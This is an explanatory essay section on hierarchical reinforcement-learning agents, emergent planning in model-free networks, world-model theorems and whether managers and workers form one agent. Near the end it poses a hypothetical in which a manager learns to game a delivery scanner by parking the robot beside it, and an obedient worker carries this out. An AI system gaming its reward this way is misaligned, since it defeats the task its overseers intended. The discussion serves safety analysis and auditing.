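Hafner and colleagues tested Director on four mazes in which a simulated ant had only a first-person camera and its body sensors. Episodes lasted up to 3,000 steps, and the only reward came from touching the goal. Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes, while a flat agent with the same kind of world model succeeded only in the smallest. The result depended on a bonus that rewarded the manager for exploring, so it doesn't show that the manager's longer view explains the success. On standard benchmarks, Director also learned many tasks with a worker that never received task reward,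 and giving the worker that reward closed the remaining gap with the flat agent.

Some of Director's commands left the long-range work to the worker. In Pong, the manager set a higher number on the score display as the goal, and the worker learned to outplay the opponent. The worker was still rewarded only for matching a target state, but the target included the score, so reaching it meant doing the task itself. In one ant maze, the manager set fewer intermediate goals as training went on and the worker learned to reach distant ones. Strict reward hiding therefore doesn't guarantee that long-range competence stays with the manager.

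*Forecaster* (2023) keeps Director's division of labour but adds a model that works on a longer timescale. Its manager uses this model to search a tree of possible futures before choosing a goal. The worker has the same job under either manager, so its rewards and inputs don't show whether its goals come from a learned reaction or from a search.

### Planning inside networks that have no explicit model

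A trained network may search even if its program contains no search procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a flat agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Its recurrent network has three layers, which run three times before every move.

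Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses them to guide its choice. To look for plans, they trained simple linear classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. The predicted moves formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

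The researchers then changed the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the classifiers' direction patterns to the network's activity so that it represented the long route. When they changed the agent's planned path, it took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random patterns. When they changed a box's planned route, the success rate was 56 to 81 per cent. These interventions show that the internal plans guide behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker and consisted mainly of examples in which it seemed to drop a blocked route and find another.

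In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for this in a network of the same design. Certain channels store future moves in each direction. Learned connections extend paths of these moves one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These connections therefore contain part of a model of how moves change positions. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative path form.

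When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 41.3 per cent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they erased 37 non-path channels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Similar structures appeared in four other networks trained separately.

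A manager trained without a model could therefore learn to plan, and so could a worker within the span of its subgoal, but this doesn't mean that the managers described here do. The Sokoban network's layers have the same grid layout as the board and run repeatedly, while HIRO's small manager has no memory to build up a plan in. The recurrent manager in FeUdal Networks is a more plausible candidate, and a language-model manager can write its plan in words. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour, such as exploring where the agent is uncertain, in model-free agents that forage in an open-ended world.

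A mathematical result suggests that broad competence leaves less room for mere reaction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals on request. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

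√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001.

The proof relies on which of two incompatible goals the agent pursues when given a choice. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An agent that can choose between "at least 60 openings in 100 pushes" and "fewer than 60" should pursue the first. If the threshold rises to 80, it should pursue the second. The threshold at which the agent switches reveals the probability. A companion theorem shows that nobody can recover a useful estimate of such probabilities from the policy of a myopic agent, one whose goals all concern the next state, even if the agent is optimal.

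The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent is built, so it also applies to a manager and a worker taken together. If the pair can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals and the worker is myopic in this strict sense, the manager must contribute to the model. Neither theorem covers HIRO's worker, which takes ten steps to reach a single subgoal.

The result also assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. A policy can contain the information in a model without using it to make predictions at run time. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even an ordinary action policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

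### Whether the manager and worker form one agent

Even if neither component plans, the two together might still be a far-sighted agent. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical agency* discusses agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. Kulveit has no finished theory of when a collection becomes an agent, and uses a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A collective counts as an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps predict what it does.

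HIRO passes this test in Ant Maze. An observer who knows the target, but none of the subgoals or torques, can predict that the ant will finish near it. Knowing only the worker's current subgoal lets the observer predict roughly the next ten steps. By Kulveit's criterion, the argument from short-sighted workers fails for the whole system, even if its description of the worker is correct.

The two descriptions are compatible. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) distinguishes between viewing a system from outside, as one actor, and from inside, as interacting parts. It notes that a single interface can present a workflow as one agent. For example, a person who sends a question to Moonshot's swarm gets one answer, however many workers contributed.

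Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that developers can get very broad capabilities by combining AI services that each perform a bounded task, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. A worker with a narrow subgoal is much like one of these services. But if a manager trained on distant reward decides which services to call, the combined system again has a component with long-range incentives. If people make those decisions, as in Hobson's proposal, the long-range goals remain theirs.

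Describing a system as separate parts proves little about it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents agents as probability distributions over outcomes and combines them by logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if one subagent gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, pooling them with equal weights produces an agent that gives each outcome 0.5. The paper proves that a given agent can be split in this way into any number of distinct subagents. Either the parts or the whole can therefore have leanings that the other lacks, so describing the worker's aims is not enough to describe the system's.

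This matters for safety because a worker trained to obey will carry out harmful commands as readily as useless ones. Suppose the parcel robot's manager earns reward for every delivery a scanner records, and the scanner sometimes records a delivery when the robot is only standing beside it. The manager can learn to send the robot there repeatedly, and under strict reward hiding, nothing in the worker's training would lead it to refuse.

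People can still look for such behaviour in the manager's commands. Director can decode its goals into images, which Hafner and colleagues suggest could help people audit failures and sometimes intervene. An image of the robot beside the scanner would be informative. A command like the one in Pong, which specifies only a higher score, would show the manager's goal but not how the worker will achieve it.

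### A learned manager compared with a fixed script

A programmer can also write the commands in advance, as in the million-move puzzle, where the prompt supplied the whole strategy. In the two-room task, a script with one route for each address works as well as a trained manager. The sources of commands differ mainly in when they take distant results into account and in what happens when something unexpected blocks a corridor.

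| Source of commands | When it takes distant results into account | Response to an unexpected blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Before the run, when a person writes it | Follows the old route unless the script covers the case |
| Managers of HIRO and FeUdal Networks | During training, by trial and error | Depends on whether training included similar blockages |
| Director's manager | During training, mostly in imagined sequences | Depends on whether training included similar blockages |
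| Forecaster's manager | During training and again at run time, by search | Can compare detours if its model predicts them correctly |

A fixed script has a clear safety advantage because no reward signal changes it, so it can't learn the trick with the scanner, and people can read it before the robot moves. But whoever writes it must already know a good plan. For a building with 1,024 rooms and ten doors that may each be open or shut, a script that lists every case needs 1,024 × 2¹⁰ routes, or about a million.

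A programmer would rather give the script a map and a standard route-finding algorithm. The script would then search for distant results at run time, as Forecaster's manager does, but a person would type in the target address and could check the rules the search follows. A manager trained on deliveries might follow the same routes, but its developers would still have to find out whether it was heading for the address or the scanner.
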